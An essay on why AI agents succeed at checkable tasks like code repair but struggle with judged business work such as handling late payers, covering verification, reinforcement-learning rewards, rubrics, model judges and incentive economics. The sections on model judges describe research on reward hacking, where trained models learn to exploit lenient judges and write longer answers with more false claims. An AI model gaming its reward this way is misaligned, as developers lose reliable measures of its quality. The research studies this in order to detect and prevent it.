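# Why AI agents do well on tasks that can be checked and worse on business processes whose quality is hard to measure

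## Checkable tasks, judged tasks and the claim about them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. A language model on its own takes in and produces text. An agent can also open a file, change a line, run the program, read the error message and try again. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines agents more broadly, as any system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy and uses tools to reach specific goals.

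In *Agentic Business Process Management*, Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's work as a loop of sensing, reasoning and acting. They contrast it with automation, which carries out predefined steps exactly. A program that emails a reminder 14 days after every invoice's due date is automation. An agent might first read the customer's recent emails, find that the customer disputes the invoice, and hold the reminder back.

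A business process is a recurring chain of steps across people and systems that serves a company goal, such as collecting late payments or taking on a new supplier. In the supplier example, which Calvanese and colleagues use, a buyer asks several suppliers for quotations, compares the offers and picks one, and the chosen supplier then has to deliver on time. People or AI agents can fill any of these roles.

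A common view is that AI agents do best on tasks where a program can easily check the result, as in mathematics and much of programming, and worse on business processes, where people must judge whether the work is good.

### What makes a task checkable

A checkable task is one whose result someone can score quickly, cheaply and with little dispute, often by running a program. The usual term in the literature is "verifiable". A judged task is one whose result people must assess for quality, and they may disagree or may not know how good it is until much later. These are two ends of a scale, and most work lies between them.

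The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from the fact that some answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some tasks run the other way: anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, and finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties make up that ease:

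1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the result of the check follows the real quality closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from worse to better.

A reward is the score that an attempt earns during reinforcement learning, the kind of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wei calls the relation proportional but measures neither side of it, so "law" is too strong a word. Wei's evidence is that most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks on which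 AI could have succeeded or failed, and the pattern is weaker evidence for the law than it appears.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy makes a similar argument by comparing AI with the computers of the 1980s. The best predictor of whether those computers would take over a job was whether a programmer could write the work as a list of rules, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, Karpathy argues, the best predictor is whether a model can practise the work. The setting must be resettable, so that each attempt can start from the same point; efficient, so that the model can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automatic process can score each one. Willison (2025) quotes a review of the year in which Karpathy describes this kind of training as the major new stage in building language models in 2025.

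Wei's list is mostly about checking results, while Karpathy's also covers the environment where the AI practices. The difference matters for business work because a company may be able to score how a negotiation ended but be unable to run the same negotiation again.

When a model can't practice a task, Karpathy expects it to rely on imitating people or on skills that happen to carry over from other training. In his account, the tasks that lag are creative tasks, strategic tasks, and tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. The last group doesn't quite fit. A task that needs a lot of context may be easy to score, and the model may do badly because nobody gave it the context.

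### Two tasks in one finance department

Suppose a company's billing software gets some invoice totals wrong because one function ignores credit notes. An agent has to repair the function. The accountants know the right totals for a few hundred old invoices, and a program can compare these with the repaired function's output. In the same department, someone has to decide which late-paying customers to remind, which to telephone, which to offer instalments, and which to stop delivering to.

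| Wei's property | Repairing the invoice function | Treating customers who pay late |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | High: prices, credits and tax rules fix each total | Low: the sales manager and the credit controller may want different things |
| Fast to verify | High: the tests finish in seconds | Low: a lost customer may take months to show |
| Scalable to verify | High: thousands of attempts can run on separate copies | Low: each customer gets only one treatment at a time |
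| Low noise | Fairly high, if the old invoices include the unusual cases | Low: customers pay, or leave, for many other reasons |
| Continuous reward | Medium: the share of invoices with the right total | High in appearance: cash received gives a fine ranking, but of the wrong thing |

Karpathy's conditions give the same result. A coding agent can restore the old code and try again repeatedly, but a threatening letter can't be unsent once a customer has received it. The company could let the agent practise on simulated customers, but the agent would then learn what works in the simulation, which may not work on real customers.

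A company is most likely to go wrong on the last row of the table, late payments, because cash collected within 30 days is easy to measure. This is a proxy measure, an easily counted stand-in for the quality the company actually wants, and it leaves out the customers the company drives away.

In an invented example, a hundred customers owe €1,000 each, and each normally brings in €2,000 of profit a year. Under a stern policy, 80 pay within 30 days, the other 20 pay by day 90, and 10 of the hundred take their business elsewhere. Under a patient policy, 70 pay within 30 days, the other 30 pay by day 90, and 2 of the hundred leave. The stern policy does better on the 30-day count, collecting €80,000 against €70,000. But both policies collect the full €100,000 by day 90, and the stern policy permanently loses €20,000 of yearly profit, compared with €4,000 under the patient one. Training an agent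 on the 30-day count would therefore make it sterner.

Feedback delay is the time between finishing a piece of work and learning whether it was good, and in debt collection it can be long. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied calls to consumers who had fallen behind on loans, partly through a randomised experiment. AI callers were substantially less effective than human ones. When humans took over the calls six days after the missed payment, much of the gap closed. A year later, though, the borrowers whom AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss further payments than borrowers who had dealt only with humans. A lender looking only at the first month would have seen the gap shrink but not the later missed payments. The study covered consumers, not business customers, and repayment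 does not show how many borrowers took their next loan elsewhere. Newer AI callers may well do better, but a lender would still have to wait a year to find out.

### Jobs that mix both kinds

Jacob Lauritzen, chief technology officer of Legora, which sells AI software to law firms, argues against sorting whole industries into checkable and uncheckable in his AI Engineer talk *Agents need more than a chat* (2026). Checking the definitions in a contract means comparing the terms it defines with the terms it uses. An agent can also draft the contract quickly, but whether the wording has its intended effect may become clear only if a dispute reaches a judge. Litigation strategy is even harder to check, since five lawyers may recommend five different strategies. Software tasks vary in the same way. A small feature is easy to test, but no test suite can establish in advance that a consumer app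 will succeed.

A single conversation can also mix checkable and judged tasks. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent that handles a refund for a frustrated customer. A few lines of code can check whether the refund went through. To assess whether the agent showed empathy, the guide uses a model judge, a language model that grades another model's work, with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Code is fast and cheap but tends to fail valid answers that its author did not foresee. Model judges can grade open-ended work but need regular comparison with human experts, who are the most reliable graders but also the slowest and most expensive.

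Even when a task is easy to check, the check can be wrong. In a test with simulated airline customers, one Claude model found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the test marked the solution as a failure.

Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei's examples are an answer key, which lets anybody mark a hard competition problem, and a good set of test cases, which saves a person from reading the code line by line. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking whether someone is a Dutch footballer, but a name missing from the list still has to be looked up. Lauritzen suggests comparing a new contract with old ones that have worked well. This is again a proxy measure, because a contract can resemble a good one and still contain a new mistake.

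Lauritzen also suggests splitting the job between the lawyer and the agent. The lawyer chooses how much risk to accept, which earlier documents to follow and what stance to take in negotiation, and the agent does the formatting and checks the definitions. The finance department could similarly adopt a rule that no customer with an open dispute gets a reminder, and a program could then check every reminder against the list of disputes. It would still be just as difficult to judge how hard to press a customer who has no dispute but has not paid.

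All this preparation takes work up front, so it is most worthwhile for tasks that recur. Business processes recur, and many of their steps are more like the invoice function example than the late payers example. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used a language model to score 17,951 tasks from a US government database of occupations on how feasible it would be to train AI on them. Tasks that need a body scored zero. The model scored the rest on eight dimensions, including how checkable the result is, how quickly feedback comes and how much of the relevant information exists in digital form. On the resulting scale of 0 to 100, payroll clerks score 75, and tax preparers and credit clerks score 71. These scores are well above the average of 56 for computing and mathematical occupations, while chief executives score low.

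The same duty can also score differently in different jobs. To prepare a report, a statistical assistant formats tables of numbers, while a chief sustainability officer weighs evidence and the views of interested parties. The scores are a model's estimates, based on a rubric, of what training could achieve, and nobody has yet compared them with what companies have automated. They are still a good reason to doubt any version of the claim that treats "business" as one kind of work.

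### Three claims in one

People who say that agents struggle with business processes may be making any of three claims. The training claim is that judged tasks are harder to train on. The deployment claim is that companies cannot tell whether an agent is good enough to deploy. The data claim is that company data are not in a form an agent can use.

Each can be true without the others. An agent might handle late payers well, using skills it learned elsewhere, while the company can't tell for a year. Or the company might have excellent measures and a capable agent, but only a salesperson knows that a customer is withholding payment over a damaged delivery. This is hidden knowledge, a fact that the right answer depends on but that isn't in the question or any document. Hidden knowledge can cause errors in checkable tasks just as easily. If the company once agreed by telephone to round one customer's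 invoices down, an agent that repairs the billing function will get that customer's totals wrong, and the tests will detect the error but not show why it happened.

Wei and Karpathy make the training claim. It would be weakened if developers put comparable effort into a judged task, with rubrics and model judges in place of tests, and independent experts found that agents improved as much there as in programming. Another explanation is that agents are good at code perhaps partly because AI companies chose to train on it. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, reports a talk in which Karpathy said that ability also depends on what the companies happen to put into training, and gave the jump in chess skill between two generations of GPT models as an example. Tasks that are easy to check but that developers have neglected could test this explanation. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink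 point to some candidates, such as the work of gas plant operators and railroad conductors, which has verifiable outcomes and quick feedback but involves little text. If agents are poor at such work now and become good once they are trained on it, then checkability made the training possible, but its timing depended on developers' choices.

The deployment claim is about what the company knows, which depends on the cost to verify, meaning what a person or firm must spend to find out whether a result is right. Anthropic describes teams without systematic tests as "flying blind" when users complain that an agent has got worse. Even a known success rate can mislead, because an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on each attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. It would be evidence against the claim if companies with trustworthy measures of an agent's work held back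 from using agents just as often as companies with none, or if a cheap early sample reliably predicted what the company learned a year later. If agents fail in ways that everyone can see, the company already knows enough, and the problem is the agent. Companies have also always hired people to do judged work without being able to measure it well, which the claim does not easily explain.

In support of the data claim, Patrick Forquer of Legora says in Legal Tech Monitor (2026) that secure access to documents, permissions, firm knowledge and well-structured context determine how far agents get into complex legal work. Legora sells software for this purpose, so its view is not neutral. Among other things, many companies lack a data model, the decisions about which things, events, links and definitions their records represent. For example, they may not have decided whether "customer" means the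 branch that ordered the goods or the parent company that pays. The data claim would fail if agents did no better with complete, well-described records. It would also look doubtful wherever a competent newcomer did the job well with exactly the same access as the agent and nobody to ask.

The obstacles agents face tend to occur together, so comparing their results in programming with their results in office work will not show which claim is right. Among the 10,045 digital tasks that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored in full, one common factor accounts for 69% of the variation across the eight dimensions. Tasks that are hard to check also tend to give slow feedback and to rely on information that isn't recorded in any system. Some of that overlap may come from the method, since the model gave all eight marks for a task in one reply, and a low mark on one dimension could have lowered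 the others. Changing one condition at a time gives better evidence, for instance by giving the same agent the same late-payment cases with and without the record of open disputes.

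## How an automatic check helps training, and what replaces it

Whether judged tasks are harder to train on depends on how training turns a score into a change in the model.

### From a score to a change in the model

A language model writes its output token by token, a token being a word or part of one. It computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one partly at random, so repeated attempts at the same task come out differently. Reinforcement learning makes use of these differences. In a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one round has four steps:

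1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, often 8 or 16.
2. A grader gives each attempt a reward. On a checkable task the grader is usually a program that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training software works out each attempt's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group.
4. The software adjusts the model so that tokens from attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens from attempts with a negative advantage become less probable. A limit on the size of each adjustment stops one lucky group from changing the model too much.

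The adjusted model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats. The formula for the third step is:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the agent that repairs the invoice function makes 8 attempts and 2 pass the tests. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. Some versions subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) uses one that would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the case with two passing attempts.

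The grader does not need to identify which line of the repair was right. Every token in a passing attempt gets the same advantage, even if the agent took useless detours before finding the bug. Such detours also occur in failing attempts, so their effects mostly cancel over thousands of attempts, while the steps that lead to a pass become more likely. In the review that Willison quotes, Karpathy says that models trained this way learned by themselves to break problems into intermediate calculations. But separating useful steps from useless ones takes a great many attempts, which is practical only if grading is cheap.

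A perfect check is of little use until the model sometimes passes it. If all 8 attempts in a group fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all 8 pass. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of its groups will contain a success.

Partial credit can help training when every attempt fails. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* discusses a programming task in which models had to reproduce an experiment and meet 14 separate requirements. Almost no attempt met all 14 until GPT-5, so the ability seemed to appear all at once, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. If eight attempts meet 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 requirements, a pass-or-fail reward gives them all zero, whereas a reward that counts requirements gives the best attempt an advantage of +1.63 and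 the worst −1.63. The essay suggests that some tasks that now look impossible to train on may be like this one, where "the obstacle was the attempts, not the task".

A check may also depend on information that the model doesn't have, such as the answer key to a mathematics competition. Kim argues in *Rethinking Verifiability* that checking an answer without the key is almost as hard as finding it. Such a check can still be used for training, since the model can practise on old problems with known answers and then work on new ones without a key.

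Company archives can provide correct answers to check against too, as the old invoices do for the billing function. The archive is much less useful for late payers, because it shows only what each customer did after the treatment they received, not what they would have done after a different one.

### What a poor or slow grader does

Suppose a grader makes random errors at a rate e. It passes good work with probability 1 − e and bad work with probability e, so the expected difference in reward between them is 1 − 2e. With a perfect grader the difference is 1. It falls to 0.8 at an error rate of 10%, to 0.5 at 25%, and to 0 at 50%, where the grader is no better than chance. Training can still work with a noisy grader, but it needs more attempts. If half of the attempts are good and the error rate is 25%, the model needs roughly four times as many attempts to learn the same amount as with a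 perfect grader.

Motwani and colleagues derive a similar result for a judge that compares two pieces of work. The average gain in quality from letting the judge choose, rather than choosing at random, is the average difference in quality between the two pieces × (the judge's accuracy − 0.5). Accuracy here gives more weight to pairs that differ more. If two drafts differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge's accuracy is 80%, the gain is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.06. They also prove that, in an idealised version of training, a small training step improves the model in proportion to this gain.

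This is encouraging for judged tasks, because the judge only has to be right more often than not and doesn't have to be able to write the better draft itself. But the gain shrinks to zero if the model's drafts all become the same quality, and it turns negative if the judge starts to favour worse drafts.

A consistent bias in a model judge's scores is more dangerous than random noise, because averaging many scores removes the noise but leaves the bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. In this account, reward hacking means that training raises the bias instead of the quality.

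Suppose an agent writes eight letters to a late-paying customer. Four are short and deserve 7 out of 10, and four are long and deserve 6. A fair grader gives the short letters an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. A grader that adds 2 points for length scores the long letters 8, so the advantages swap signs and the agent learns to write long letters. Grading every letter a hundred times wouldn't prevent this, because the grader would add the 2 points each time.

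Slow feedback limits the number of training rounds. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a small model on competition mathematics in 60 rounds of about a thousand attempts each, which took 2.6 hours on one machine. If each round had to wait 90 days to see whether customers paid, 60 rounds would take almost 15 years. A large lender could try more letters in each round, but it would still have to wait for the results before starting the next. Wei thinks the speed of iteration is why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

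The lender could avoid the wait by training a second model to predict from the letter whether the customer will pay. That model would then grade the letters, with its own random errors and biases.

### Testing verifier's law

This mechanism explains why Wei's verifier's law, that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify, should be roughly true. It gives no reason to expect ease of training to be exactly proportional to ease of verification, as Wei words it. The second half of the law is that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

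Keles, a blogger whose earlier writing on the subject Wei recommends, objects to this second half with the example of prime factorisation. A program can check a proposed list of prime factors by multiplying them and comparing the result with the original number. But the check doesn't show how far a wrong list is from the right one, so a model can't use it to improve gradually. In chess or programming, comparing two attempts shows which is better. Keles therefore proposes "verifiable progress" as the real requirement.

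The fifth property on Wei's list, that solutions can be ranked, is close to this. Wei adds that pass-or-fail results become a continuous score when averaged over many examples. That works if some of the examples are easy enough to pass, but in Keles's example of factoring very large numbers, the average stays at zero. The example therefore shows that easy verification is not sufficient, though Wei can reply that factoring such numbers may not be "possible to solve".

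The law explains chatbots less easily, because developers improved them a great deal without an exact check. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. Nobody can prove that an answer to a request for advice is correct, but the reward model can score it in a fraction of a second.

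Yin and colleagues compared this kind of training with training on an exact check. They used the same training method and 5,000 prompts in each case, changing only the kind of prompt and reward. They mainly studied Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that its developer had not yet tuned for conversation. MATH500 consists of competition math problems, HumanEval of short programming tasks, and AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard of open-ended requests. Scores on the last two measure how often a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to a reference model's.

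| Training, from Yin and colleagues | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Imitating 5,000 chat conversations | 46.2 | 64.6 | 2.6 | 12.6 |
| Mathematics prompts, exact check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

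The last row fits the law poorly in two ways. Training on chat, a judged task, produced very large gains in chat. It also improved mathematics and programming almost as much as training on mathematics with an exact check did, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. The model trained with the exact check still scored a few points higher than the one trained on chat on the hardest competition problems (14.3% against 11.7%) and on MBPP, a second set of short programming tasks (61.1% against 56.4%). Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned something about correctness from the human preferences it was trained on.

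The size of the chat gains depends on which model judges the answers. When the researchers replaced their judge model with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 21.9% and the mathematics-trained model's fell from 29.9% to 8.9%, so the chat-trained model still scored higher. It also kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting. However, no people judged the answers, and both the models and the tasks were small. A model that gives better single replies to chat requests may still be bad at a long piece of work.

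### Whether skill in mathematics carries over

Karpathy's two fallbacks for tasks that a model can't practise are imitation and carried-over skills. Imitation did badly in Yin's experiment, where the model that copied chat conversations scored lower on both chat benchmarks than it had before training. The dataset was small, so the result is weak evidence about the far larger collections that AI companies use, but it suggests that a few thousand examples of good work can be a poor substitute for practice.

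Skills learned on tasks that can be checked did carry over to other tasks. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, how far this goes. Amodei put 90% on AI reaching the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and was very confident about tasks that can be verified. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" was about tasks that can't, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a basic scientific discovery or writing a novel.

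Patel objected that this emphasis on verification suggests doubt that the models generalise, since people become good at both kinds of task. Amodei replied that models already generalise substantially from verifiable tasks to others, and gave this as the reason for being almost sure. Amodei still worries that AI might do all the verifiable tasks and many of the others, but never quite all of them.

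Amodei's main argument compared reinforcement learning with the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to handle tasks it had not been trained for. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course as it spreads from mathematics competitions to programming and then to many other tasks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees but adds that models do worse on tasks unlike those they trained on.

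Amodei gave no figures for how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on tasks whose quality must be judged, but Yin's results allow a rough estimate. Training on mathematics with an exact check raised the AlpacaEval score by 25.6 percentage points, about 45% of the 56.9-point gain from training on chat itself. On Arena-Hard, the mathematics training produced about 71% of the gain from chat training.

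Training on more checkable questions did little to close the gap. General-Reasoner, a model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, drawn from many subjects, but scored about the same in chat as the model trained only on mathematics. This is some evidence against Amodei's expectation that broader training will solve the problem. But these questions all had short answers, and the leading companies now train much larger models on long tasks with tools. That training could well transfer better.

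### Rubrics in place of tests

A rubric makes explicit the standard for a good answer, which a reward model's single score leaves hidden. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, based on a reference answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini marked them against the rubric, and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO used the marks to train the small model.

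In one version of the method, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that an answer meets. An essential criterion has a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. In this scheme, an exact check is a rubric with a single criterion.

A rubric for a letter to a late payer might have four criteria: the letter states the right amount (essential), says whom to contact about a dispute (important), offers instalments (optional) and avoids threats (pitfall). The weights add up to 2.9. A letter that meets every criterion except offering instalments earns 2.6 ÷ 2.9, or 0.90. A letter that meets the first three criteria but threatens the customer earns 2.0 ÷ 2.9, or 0.69, a fairly good mark even though the company may regret sending it.

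Gunjal and colleagues tested several kinds of reward on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. A model trained on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%, which rose to 31.7% when the judge could see a reference answer. Rubrics that a model wrote with the help of reference answers did best, at 35.9%, followed by rubrics written by people, at 34.8%. Rubrics written without reference answers reached only 32.0%. A model trained to imitate expert answers again came last, at 20.4%.

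Much of a rubric's value seems to come from the expert knowledge behind it, since a fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer is concise, did worse than criteria written for each question. A business therefore needs someone who knows what a good answer looks like in each kind of case before it can start training the agent. The best results came from a version in which the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark, so the weighted sum may not be the best way to combine the criteria.

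GPT-4o-mini marked the answers both during training and in the final evaluation, which weakens the main comparison. If the trained model had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes, its final score would have risen too.

### How often model judges agree with experts

Later research by a team at the same company, Scale AI, tested how well model judges match human experts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with experts who marked medical and scientific answers against a rubric. The models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts even if one is rare. The researchers say this is within the range of agreement between human experts on two benchmarks of professional work.

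In creative writing, experts agree only moderately. Motwani and colleagues cite earlier research that found a kappa of about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In their own study, three professional annotators compared pairs of stories and were unanimous on 70.8% of them. If none of them declared a tie, any two annotators agreed about 81% of the time on average. These figures are not comparable with the macro-F1 scores, because the measures differ and choosing between two stories is a different task from checking one criterion.

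On rubric questions, then, the best model judges seem to agree with experts about as much as another expert would, but they can still be wrong. When two experts disagree about an answer, a reward based on at least one of their views would train the model in the wrong direction. Even when they agree, both could be making a mistake that only a later outcome would reveal, such as a customer leaving after a year.

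Cheaper judges are less reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several with the majority verdict of the three leading models. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with that verdict on about 92% of criteria, but GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, agreed on only 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. A lenient judge gives the model being trained more to exploit than one that errs at random.

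Clear criteria help weaker judges. Gunjal and colleagues gave judge models of different sizes pairs of medical answers, one approved by a practitioner and one deliberately made worse. Every judge picked the approved answer more often when it had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved the most. This test is easier than real training, where nobody has planted the faults and the model being trained keeps finding new ways to score well.

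### Models that learn to please the judge

Agreement figures like these usually measure a judge's accuracy on answers from a model that hasn't yet been trained against it. If the judge misses some faults, answers with those faults earn high rewards during training and become more common, which lowers the judge's accuracy.

Mahmoud and colleagues measured this during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubrics, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. After every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three leading models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share of these apparent gains rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

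With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The difference also showed on HealthBench, which used neither training judge. The model with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended. Larger models exploited the weak judge just as much.

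The judges tended to make three kinds of mistake. They credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated something the answer only implied as if it had been stated, or accepted a statement that was on the right topic but wasn't what the criterion asked for. The proportions of the three were nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes.

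A better judge did not solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. The researchers had the three leading models compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the stronger judge. They chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubric, but the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness had improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

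One likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors and other things it should avoid. Listing the facts that belong in a good answer is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead. The model therefore learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The researchers show only a correlation, and they ran each set-up once. Still, the same could easily happen with a business rubric that lists everything a customer report should cover but doesn't penalize excessive length.

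Reward models have the same weakness. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites earlier research in which training against a learned reward model first improved output quality and then, past a certain point, reduced it. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models trained without a reliable check tend to produce open-ended writing that is fluent but low-quality, known as "AI slop".

### Making the reward harder to exploit

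Researchers have tried several remedies. *RubricArmor* describes a method for finding and repairing defects in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model can't adapt to one fixed list. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, raising scores from a stronger, separate judge by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and up to 7% on a set of research questions. The gains are modest, but the method needs almost no extra resources.

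Motwani and colleagues changed the criteria in a planned order and tested the result on people. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a story-writing model on a single criterion, such as plot coherence. Its performance on that criterion kept rising for 200 training steps, but overall story quality peaked after about 100 and then declined. Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives the newest criterion half of the total weight.

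The judge is a copy of the model from before training. For each criterion, it compares the model's 8 stories in pairs, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The method uses no human ratings and no stronger model. It relies on the idea that even a model that writes mediocre stories can often pick the better of two.

Three professional annotators then each compared 500 pairs of stories, with no fixed order that could reveal which model wrote which. They preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence against a strict version of the training claim, because story writing has no exact check and the annotators had taken no part in the training. It doesn't show that judged tasks are as easy to train on as checkable ones, because the researchers did not put the same effort into a programming task for comparison.

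The annotators also didn't compare the new method with ordinary training on a fixed rubric, so the evidence for that comparison comes from model judges. On one fiction benchmark, the new method won 73.9% of comparisons against the original model, and fixed-rubric training won 57.5%. On another, the two scored almost the same, 80.9 and 80.3.

An experiment with medical questions showed that the right kind of reward depends on how checkable the criteria are. Most of the benefit for stories came from comparing them in pairs, but scoring each medical answer separately worked nearly as well as comparing them. Motwani and colleagues explain that a medical criterion, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment, is easier to check on its own than whether a story has a clear plot. Judged tasks can therefore contain criteria that are close to checkable, and training can treat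 these differently from the rest. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, reports a study that used exact checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open ones, which worked better than either kind of reward alone.

This grading is expensive compared with running a test suite. Eight stories make 28 pairs, and judging each pair on 13 criteria takes 364 comparisons for a single prompt. A company training an agent to write letters to late payers could afford this, since a model judge costs far less than a person. But it would first have to write the criteria and check the judge's decisions against those of its own credit controllers. It would also have to repeat that check during training, because the judge may become less accurate.

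Most of the experiments above score a single answer. Long tasks are harder to score because an agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees the result, and one mark has to cover them all. Motwani and colleagues propose training such agents in stages, for example finding sources, combining them and writing the report, with separate criteria for each stage. They have not yet tested this. In the late-payment process, the first stage would be to collect the invoices and open disputes, which a program can check against the company's records if the records are complete. The later choice of whether to press the customer or wait would still need a judge, whose score would be a guess at a result the company won't know for months.

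## Economic models of checking and delegation

Long before AI, companies paid people for work that was hard to measure. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay a worker whose job has several parts when only some are easy to measure.

One of their examples is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Piece rates in a factory can similarly lead workers to make more units of lower quality. If the factory controls quality well, the workers may wear out the machines instead.

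In the model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each part of the job, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a bonus on measured results. With a single measured result, the job is worth this much to the worker:

value of the job = expected pay − cost of effort − ½ × r × b² × σ²

Here b is the bonus per unit of the result, σ² is the variance of the random error in measuring it, and r is how strongly the worker dislikes risk. Doubling the bonus quadruples the last term, which the employer has to make up for in pay. Economists already explained weak bonuses this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that when the worker's cost depends on total effort, a bonus for one part of the job draws effort away from the others, even if the employer can measure the rewarded part perfectly.

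Suppose a credit controller works 40 hours a week. An hour of pressing late payers earns the company €100 and an hour of settling disputes earns it €150, but only the pressing shows up in the 30-day cash count. On a fixed wage, the controller divides the week equally between the two tasks and the company earns €5,000. With a bonus on the cash count, the controller works 44 hours, all of them pressing late payers, and the company earns €4,400 before paying the bonus.

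Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure one part of a job, the smaller the bonus should be for the parts that compete with it for attention, and that sometimes there should be no bonus at all. This helps answer the objection that the deployment claim does not explain why companies hire people for judged work. Companies can hire them because most people do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage, and because an employer can restrict what else employees do with their time.

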